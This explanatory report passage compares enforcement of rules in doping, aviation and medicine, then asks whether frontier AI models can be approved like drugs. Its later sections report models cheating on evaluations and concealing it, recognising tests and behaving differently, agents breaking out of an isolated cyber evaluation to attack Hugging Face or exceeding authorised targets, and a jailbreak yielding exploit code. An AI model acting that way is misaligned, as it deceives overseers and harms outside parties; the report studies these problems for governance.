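Athletes had to tap "yes" twice to reach the questions, and some may have kept tapping it without reading, which could have inflated the estimate. The fastest respondents gave more "yes" answers. When the researchers removed the fastest 30 percent or more, the Daegu estimate fell to 30 or 31 percent, which they treat as a minimum. Dopers who lied would have lowered the estimate, and it is hard to see why many clean athletes would falsely confess.

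The results appeared nearly six years after the survey because WADA, which had paid for it, and the athletics federation spent years negotiating over who could authorise publication.

The strongest criticism comes from Andrea Petróczi, who worked on the original survey. The athletes in Daegu also answered the doping question in a second format. They read five statements, four about birthdays and one saying that they had doped, and reported only how many were true. The answers "0" and "5" shared one button so that a doper for whom all five statements were true would not stand out. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so one athlete in 16 should have pressed that button, however common doping was. About one in eight did, a sign that many had not followed the instructions.

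After allowing for this, *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 21.2 percent of the Daegu athletes had doped and that 31.9 percent had not followed the instructions. It noted that most similar surveys of elite athletes put the doping rate between 0 and 25 percent, and warned against assuming that the highest figure must be closest to the truth.

The original team replied in Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. They pointed out that the second format had estimated dietary supplement use at the Pan-Arab Games at only 8.6 percent of athletes, whereas other research suggests about 70 percent. The team suspected that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. A model that allows for lost counts gives an estimate of 36.7 percent for doping in Daegu.

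| Measure of doping at Daegu, 2011 | Result |
|---|---|
| Drug tests on 440 athletes | 0.5% |
| Birthday survey, all answers | 43.6% |
| Birthday survey, without the fastest respondents | 30–31% |
| Counting survey, as analysed by Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% |
| Counting survey, as analysed by Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% |

The supplement result is a serious problem for the lower estimate. But the rival model fits the Daegu answers less well than the model it is meant to replace, and lost counts probably don't explain everything. In a separate study by James and colleagues, which Petróczi's team discusses, the two formats gave nearly the same figure for use of certain supplements, around 60 percent, but gave 12.8 and 55.4 percent for doping. If lost counts were the whole explanation, the supplement figures should have diverged too.

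The true share of dopers in Daegu is uncertain, but the tests clearly missed many of them. Even the bottom of Petróczi's range, 9.7 percent, is about 20 times the share who tested positive. Perfect laboratories would not close the whole gap, because a test detects only what is in the body that day, while the survey asked about a whole year. WADA also uses biological passports, which track an athlete's blood over time, and data from these passports have suggested that about 14 percent of elite track and field athletes were doping. None of these figures describes doping today, as Ulrich and colleagues say of theirs.

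At many major events, the host country's anti-doping agency has helped choose which athletes to test, and it may be tempted to go easy on its own team. In June 2026 WADA announced measures to give test planning and athlete selection at major events to an independent body, as the Olympics already do, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). Boeing engineers who certify Boeing's aircraft for the FAA have a similar conflict of interest, but sport has less need to rely on insiders, because outsiders can choose athletes for urine tests without years of specialist knowledge.

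WADA also has money problems. The United States has left $11.4 million in dues unpaid since 2023, a large sum for an agency whose newly approved budget is $56.3 million. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, has said that sport will never eliminate doping entirely (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*).

### Leaving for a rival event

Athletes who don't want to follow the rules can also compete elsewhere. The first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, openly allowed doping. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters who competed had taken substances such as testosterone, growth hormone or EPO, a drug that helps the blood carry oxygen. They did not publish who took what, or how much, according to Oetiker (2026), *Enhanced Games end with only one new world record*.

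The event allowed FDA-approved drugs, so these athletes were not taking substances that S0 forbids. They used the drugs off-label, and WADA bans testosterone, growth hormone and EPO under other parts of its list.

Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He wore one of the high-tech suits that swimming banned in 2010, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the drugs. Global Times' *Enhanced Games spark backlash* reported that some viewers also thought the broadcast clock stopped before he touched the wall.

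Several winners at the 2026 Enhanced Games said they had taken no performance-enhancing drugs. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, slower than his personal best of 9.76 and Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, which he had promised to break. Tristan Evelyn won the women's race in 11.25 seconds, which would have eliminated her in the heats at the 2025 world championships, according to Mata (2026), *Full results from Enhanced Games 2026 and world record comparisons*. The results are weak evidence of how well the drugs work, because the athletes chose whether to take them and the field was small.

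WADA called the event "dangerous and irresponsible", and Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, said that nobody in his sport took it seriously. Times set there do not count as official records.

The money may matter more to athletes than the records. Folsom's *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (2026) reports that every competitor at the Enhanced Games earned something. Each winner received $250,000, and Gkolomeev received another $1 million for his finishing time. The crowd of about 2,500 attended by invitation, so ticket sales did not fund the prizes. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) reports that the company behind the event hopes to sell performance enhancers online under medical supervision, so the competition is partly an advertisement.

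A federation's threat to exclude people works only to the extent that they want to take part in its events. Hunter Armstrong, an American swimmer who says he raced clean, won the 50 metres backstroke at the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas. He told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, that eight members of the US national team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter the next Enhanced Games. They may not sign up, and the event will last only as long as investors are willing to pay for it.

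## When does enforcement against unapproved use work?

A ban from the world championships matters less to a swimmer who can earn prize money at the Enhanced Games. The economist Gary Becker put this kind of choice into a formula in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In his formula, people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else.

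### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *p* the probability of punishment and *f* the penalty, expressed in money. An offender who escapes punishment keeps *g*, and one who doesn't ends up with *g* − *f*. Someone who cares only about the average result, whom economists call risk neutral, therefore expects *g* − *pf* and will comply when

*p* × *f* > *g*.

Suppose a company can gain $1 million by selling an unapproved product. If the chance of being punished is 1 percent, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter the company. If the chance is 20 percent, any penalty over $5 million is enough.

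The relevant probability of punishment covers all violations, including those nobody discovers. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that it is the product of the probabilities at several steps (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). For example, an authority might discover 10 percent of violations, bring a case against half of those offenders and win 80 percent of its cases. Despite the authority's high success rate in court, an offender's overall risk of punishment would be only 4 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed $25 million.

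Catching very few offenders and fining them enormously doesn't work well in practice, for several reasons. Becker showed that this could save a government money if offenders were risk neutral, because inspectors and courts cost money while raising a fine costs almost nothing.

Bankruptcy limits how well large fines deter. A company with $20 million can't pay a fine of $100 million, so at a 1 percent risk of being fined it expects to lose only $200,000, much less than the $1 million it gains from unapproved use. To deter it, the authority would have to raise the risk above 5 percent. Prison can deter people who can't pay, but it is expensive. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, which lowers the probability of punishment.

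A foreign website may face almost no risk of punishment, in which case no penalty is large enough to deter it. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval regulation depends on detecting violations, and that it helps to have an organisation to punish. When the authority cannot reach the seller, it has to stop the goods at the border or act against someone within its jurisdiction.

Offenders also differ in how much they gain. Friedman (1981) imagines 100 people who would each gain $1,000 from a crime and one who would gain $20,000. An expected punishment of $1,001 deters the first 100. Raising it to $11,111 still doesn't deter the last person, but increases the cost of punishing him from $100 to $1,111. Some violations will therefore continue even under a sensible policy, and the violators may be those with the most to gain.

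### Is certainty better than severity?

Real offenders seem to respond more to the probability of being caught than to the size of the penalty, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment."

One study that Nagin reviews found almost no drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and faced the tougher adult courts. In California, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 percent lower than those of similar offenders with one such conviction, but the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that the imminent threat of a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive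 to pay overdue court fines.

Becker could explain this pattern only by assuming that offenders like taking risks, since a risk-averse person would respond more to the size of the penalty. Nagin explains it more convincingly by noting that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and their friends' respect, whatever sentence follows. A licensed company faces a similar risk, because customers and business partners may leave before a court rules.

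Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters for deterrence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024) ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

Most of this research concerns street crime, and the evidence on companies is less encouraging. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's research site, rates corporate deterrence strategies "ineffective" in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Reviewers pooled five studies of laws, 18 of regulatory policies and ten of punishments, and found that none of the three had a statistically significant effect on offending by companies. The review behind the rating, also titled *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, did report a small deterrent effect from laws.

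That rating is probably too harsh. The pooled studies compared companies or places at one point in time, and inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. A heavily inspected industry may therefore have more violations than others even if the inspections are working.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) analysed 58 studies of corporate offending. Combinations of measures consistently deterred offending, while single measures had weaker or inconsistent effects. They recommend combining regular inspections with cooperation or education, but their analysis doesn't show which combination works best.

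### Starting with a warning

One well-known way to combine measures is the "enforcement pyramid", which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes how the regulator begins by explaining the rule and trying to persuade the company to follow it. If that fails, the regulator sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties. Criminal penalties and the loss of a licence come last.

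Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies have mixed motives. Many obey a rule because it is the law, and a regulator who treats them as crooks will lose their goodwill and teach them to look for loopholes. Others will take advantage of any regulator who only persuades. The regulator should therefore cooperate first, become tougher if the company cheats, and relax again when it complies.

A mild first penalty can still deter if it leads to closer attention later. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested a model meant to explain why people often comply even though inspections are rare. In the model, the regulator moves violators into a group with a different risk of inspection and a different fine. Participants' behaviour in the laboratory changed less sharply than the model predicted, so regulators shouldn't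 expect people to calculate as precisely as the model assumes.

The early enforcement steps depend on a credible threat of the last one. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, accepts that the enforcement pyramid needs a "big stick" at the top and that big sticks are expensive. An FDA warning letter carries more weight with a pharmacy that could lose its licence than with an anonymous peptide seller.

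Graduated enforcement also suits some violations much better than others. A drone owner who has never heard of Remote ID may need only an explanation. But warning someone who forges certificates for engine parts would give him time to destroy the evidence while the parts remained in use.

There is little evidence for the whole scheme. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, write that researchers had built it on substantial evidence but had rarely tested it as a whole. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests that it works best where regulators can align the law and local morality. This hypothesis is plausible, since patients who think a copied weight-loss drug is the only version they can afford may see little wrong with buying it.

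### Prices, quality and illegal supply

Punishing sellers affects prices partly as a tax does. If a seller of unapproved vials expects to lose an average of $10 per vial to fines and seizures, he needs to charge about $10 more to make the trade worthwhile. By Becker's reasoning, sellers who enjoy risk will accept a smaller increase and cautious ones will want a larger one. A ban that nobody enforces may hardly raise the price.

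When enforcement raises the price of a banned product, it discourages some buyers, but sellers may take in more money overall. Suppose the price rises from $100 to $150 and sales fall from 1,000 units to 800. Total spending rises from $100,000 to $120,000, and the extra money can attract new sellers. If sales fell to 600 units instead, spending would drop to $90,000. Sales are more likely to fall that far when buyers have a lawful product they like almost as much.

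Illegal markets can become very large. Becker reproduces a presidential commission's estimate that Americans spent about $8 billion on illegal goods and services in the mid-1960s, mainly on gambling. Governments spent about $3 billion on police, prosecutors and courts for all crimes. These figures don't show whether the bans worked, because nobody knows how much people would have spent without them.

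An unapproved product can be cheaper than an approved one. Compounded semaglutide cost much less than Wegovy, partly because the pharmacies that copied it hadn't paid for the original trials. Enforcement would have had to raise the price of the compounded version a lot before patients switched back to Wegovy on cost alone.

Quality is likely to suffer because buyers have trouble checking what they get and may have nobody to sue, which gives sellers a reason to spend less on purity. A seller who wants repeat customers still has some reason to be careful. A laboratory found the wrong dose in many of the peptide samples it analysed, but without similar samples from before the 2023 restrictions, it isn't possible to say how much the restrictions contributed.

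### Five explanations compared

Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that help the FDA control medicines. A molecule is easy to identify, and the number of companies is manageable. Insurers also act as a check, because they generally pay only when a patient uses a licensed provider and a drug on an accepted list. The enforcement cases in medicine suggest that it also helps if a lawful substitute exists and a rule is in place before the product has spread.

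None of the five explains every case in medicine, aviation and sport.

| Enforcement should work better if | Medicine | Aviation | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can recognise the unapproved item | Contradicted: shops openly sell unauthorised e-cigarettes | Mixed: airlines traced forged parts that looked genuine, but only after an engineer raised the alarm | Fits: swimsuits are easier to police than drugs |
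| There are few suppliers | Fits: the larger compounders mostly stopped, while many smaller ones carried on | Mixed: airliner makers are easy to find, but one parts seller escaped notice for four years | Fits for equipment: 21 swimsuit makers submitted their products |
| Intermediaries can refuse it | Mixed: insurers can refuse to pay, but vape shops profit from selling | Fits: airlines grounded aircraft with suspect parts, while hobby drones need no airline | Fits for equipment: race organisers risk having results invalidated |
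| A lawful substitute exists | Contradicted: patients still wanted copies when the brand-name drugs were available | Contradicted: AOG Technics found buyers although genuine parts existed | Fits for swimsuits: swimmers could race in permitted ones |
| The rule comes before the product spreads | Fits: e-cigarettes and copied weight-loss drugs were already widespread | Fits: many drones still had no Remote ID on record after the deadline | Contradicted: swimming banned suits that record-breakers already wore, while doping persists under old bans |

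The swimsuit ban is the clearest evidence that a late rule can succeed. A product that is easy to recognise is easier to police only if someone with the power to act is there to see it. Every competitive race already had officials who could see what the swimmers were wearing. E-cigarettes are also easy to recognise, but few federal officers visit the shops that sell them.

Lawful substitutes seem to matter less than one might expect, because price can outweigh everything else. The AOG case is a little different because its customers thought they were buying genuine parts, and a good supply of genuine parts doesn't protect buyers from convincing forgeries.

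Intermediaries have the best record of the five, but the deterrence condition applies to them too, so they need a reason to refuse unapproved products. Airlines and vape shops could both refuse such a product, but only the airline clearly loses by accepting it.

These comparisons don't show how much each condition contributes. Airliners have easily identified makers and powerful intermediaries, and their approval rules came long before the latest models, so we can't tell which advantage matters most. There are also so few cases that one more could change the ranking.

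### The violations nobody finds

Enforcement records include only detected violations. At the athletics championships in Daegu, drug tests caught only a small fraction of the doping that surveys suggested, so the test results alone would have made the ban look very effective.

Undetected violations also make it impossible to calculate the probability of punishment in the deterrence condition. If an authority has punished 100 companies, its enforcement record would look the same whether there were 1,000 violators or 10,000. With 1,000 violators, the risk of punishment was 10 percent, and deterring a $1 million gain takes a penalty above $10 million. With 10,000, the risk was 1 percent, and the penalty has to be above $100 million.

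A rise in the number of cases is just as hard to interpret. The FDA's many warning letters about weight-loss drugs could reflect more violations, more staff time or a new political priority. Successful deterrence leaves no record, because a company that decides not to sell an unapproved product has no reason to announce it.

Famous cases show how a system can fail, but they are also a poor sample for judging how often it does. AOG Technics became well known because one airline queried a part, and a more careful forger might not have been caught. Investigators studied thalidomide and the 737 MAX because people suffered terrible harm, whereas few people write reports about an unapproved product that had no noticeable effect.

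Random inspections would give a better estimate. If inspectors examined 200 shipments chosen at random and found six violations, the true rate would probably lie between about 1 and 6 percent. The estimate would still leave out violations that inspectors couldn't detect, such as a convincingly forged certificate. Random checks also take time that regulators could spend on companies they already suspect.

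## Do frontier AI models meet the conditions that approval depends on?

An authority approving AI models would first have to decide what counts as one product, and then find tests that measure its risks. In their 2024 paper, Carpenter and Ezell describe six conditions that make approval workable for medicines, and they doubt that frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | How medicine meets it |
|---|---|
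| An identifiable product | The authority approves a particular molecule or device |
| Identifiable firms | Patents, high costs and applications to the regulator reveal who is developing a drug |
| Tests that measure known risks | Researchers know many of the likely harms and can estimate how often they occur |
| Visible testing | Companies must register experimental drugs, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials |
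| Visible development | A secret drug is hard to sell, because insurers pay only for listed products |
| A supportive industry structure | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors help to enforce the rules |

They don't regard the obstacles as permanent, because the approval of medicines took most of a century to develop. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval for AI, also recommends several preparatory steps before a government applies it to frontier models. Since 2024 the doubts about products and tests have grown, while the largest training runs are still hard to hide.

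### What would the authority approve?

A tablet contains the same molecule in a clinical trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model's capabilities depend partly on the software around it, which both developers and customers can change.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models with puzzle games, published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

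With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the maker's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
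| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure how well a model works with the features its maker designed for it. But if an authority refused any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of some dangerous skill, a gap this large would let the choice of harness decide the outcome. Cost would not deter a customer from using the higher-scoring harness, since the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent run about $26,000.

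OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when run with OpenAI's own harness.

A poor result may therefore reflect the harness more than the model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a published account of the model's risks and tests, OpenAI wrote that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets. An authority would have to ask how hard the testers had tried to make Sol succeed.

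Safeguards also change what a model will do, and this can differ between customers. OpenAI reported that in one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The company makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. It also planned to limit the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

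One name may refer to more than one AI model. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, some of its products kept using the July versions, and OpenAI had to distinguish them by month. A drug company that changed a drug's molecule but kept its brand name would have to explain the change to the FDA.

The weights are the easiest unit to identify, because anyone can check whether two files are identical. They are also what a thief would get. But most of the public will only use the model with its safeguards, often with tools such as a web browser. An authority would probably need to test both the bare weights and the product as sold, with the maker's best harness. It couldn't test every combination of tools that customers might add later.

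An unclear unit also makes it harder to learn from experience. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. A hospital and a bank that report problems with Astra may be using it with very different settings, safeguards and tools, which would make their reports harder to combine.

### Who would need approval?

The companies that train frontier models are well known, and there are few of them because training is expensive. It may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI. Fairly few researchers can significantly advance the technology.

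A few large firms dominate frontier AI, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in such industries. Large firms can afford compliance departments, which also make a company easier for officials to understand. Cheaper training, or cheap ways of improving existing models, could bring in many smaller developers without such departments.

The businesses that build products on these models are much harder to supervise. They can add or weaken safeguards, but they often lack the expertise to test the result and can't see the developer's confidential information. An authority might want to approve their actions as well as the developer's.

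Medicine leaves much of this last step to doctors, who can lose their licences or be sued. AI has no comparable profession between the developer and the user.

### Can tests measure the risks?

Carpenter and Ezell think the most important obstacle may be that AI testing is a poor fit with medicine's large samples and well-defined risks. Researchers have spent decades studying how drugs damage the liver, so FDA reviewers know what to look for and can estimate how likely the damage is. A general-purpose model could cause harms that nobody has thought to list.

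Testers often look for such harms by "red-teaming", or attacking a model to find its flaws, but they tend to try scenarios that people have already imagined. Bank regulators had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even a model's ability to do ordinary work can be hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

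Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or breaks the rules of a task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
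| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it without data on several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on what the test is for. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. An authority worried about cyberattacks might care more that the model found a weakness in the test and used it. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem when patients drop out, and researchers normally decide in advance how to count them.

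METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied. That was reasonable for an adviser, but an authority that refused a model on similar grounds would have trouble defending the decision in court.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and then behave worse with customers.

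In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked them which were which. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction about 89 percent of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

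These figures may overstate the problem, because the researchers asked the models directly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The real interactions came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's private traffic.

Models don't always say when they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models voiced this suspicion extremely rarely in its experiments. Anthropic monitored signals inside Claude Opus 4.6 during training and found one class linked to suspicion of testing in about one in 1,000 records. But Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model voiced such suspicions rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

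Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that almost all the models in one experiment gave less biased answers when every request began by telling them they were being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about testing in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

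The two results are compatible. A notice from the user may work like an instruction to behave well, and deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove what the model has already picked up from the task.

A model can learn to behave differently in tests than it does with users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with users. An authority could try the same method, but only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals.

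*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning prone to act against its developers' intentions, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Under approval regulation, someone would have to decide whether to reject such a model or approve it without that evidence.

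### Who can see the testing?

An AI company can test a model thousands of times on its own servers without telling anyone, and could then publish only the best result. A drug company can't easily hide a trial on thousands of patients, because hospitals, doctors and the FDA would all know about it.

For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and Sol's unedited written reasoning. Ordinary customers get much less access. But METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

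Formal oversight takes a lot of work. In banking, according to Carpenter and Ezell, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and officials see hundreds or even thousands of figures about each institution every quarter. The two also found that AI developers documented their models inconsistently and had reasons to withhold information.

### What a large training run reveals

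A developer will struggle to hide the use of tens of thousands of chips for a new model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long. If the developer owns its data centre, the chip supplier still knows about the sale, and the electricity use is hard to conceal. An authority can use this information to decide where to look, although it doesn't show what the model can do.

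Barnett notes that relatively few data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He thinks officials could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no formal record, and developers may learn to split a large training run among many small sites.

Even when a training run is visible, regulators need a rule for deciding whether it should be regulated. Laws commonly use the total number of operations, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training above a set limit illegal. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference, so even people who want such a limit disagree about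 how much computation is dangerous.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that suggest the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, the computation needed to train an equally capable one would fall to 10^25 operations in a little over two years at the slower rate, or in less than seven months at the faster rate.

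Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving it more computing time for each answer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Extra computing time for answers involves no training, and none of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* examined covers it.

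*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined score for the computation used in training and in answering. This would describe a model's abilities better than training computation alone, but users often decide how long a model works on a problem, so an authority couldn't know the total in advance. Computation thresholds are more useful for deciding which developers to examine than for deciding which models are safe.

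### Training, internal use or release?

Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models before they are trained, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

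An authority can't test a model before it is trained, but it could examine the developer's security, its plans and the results from earlier models. The FDA similarly relies on animal results before the first human trial. This pre-training evidence would be a poor guide if the new model turned out to be much more capable than its predecessors.

Requiring approval only at public release gives the authority a finished model to test, but a model can cause harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can take actions with software tools. These agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered these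 agents.

OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an evaluation for misaligned behaviour before staff can use it. It has also introduced stricter isolation and monitors the full record of what its models do. The evaluation happens earlier than approval before release would, but OpenAI runs it and can change the rules.

OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, attacked beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Carpenter and Ezell's warning about imagined scenarios applies here, since the company designed this test after the accident. A score of zero is also weak evidence unless the sample is large. Zero failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 percent, or 36 agents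 in a group of 1,200. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment evaluations can show only so much when a model recognises that it is being tested.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows a gap in any rule that waits for test results, because the test itself was dangerous. An authority would need to set conditions for testing, as the FDA does for experimental drugs. For example, before giving a new model any hacking task, a developer might have to show that its test systems were cut off from the internet.

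Requiring approval before release would still be useful, because release brings in far more users, some of whom want to do harm. Release can also happen in steps. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Each step could produce evidence for the next, much as early drug trials do, if someone other than the developer can refuse the next step.

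One approval check is not enough to catch a model that has learned to hide its behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether it has, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

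## How has the United States government held back AI models since June 2026?

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, left US officials in a similar position because developers could refuse. On 12 June, the government showed that it could take a model off the market anyway. It has since persuaded OpenAI to release another model in stages, decided to keep its model review rules secret, and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

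Under the June order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold. If so, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners, according to the text in the Federal Register. The partners may get the model well before the public does, although summaries often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

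The order does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming, and it gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked early on whether the government might use its access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. It added that a classified process could let officials widen the review without public notice.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

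Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June it imposed export controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. Gizmodo reported that his letter did not mention cybersecurity. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

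The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can use that regulation when they see an unacceptable risk that an export will end up in military-intelligence use, according to HEAL Security.

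Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June he wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter to the last. Others count 19 because Fable 5's users did not regain access until 1 July.

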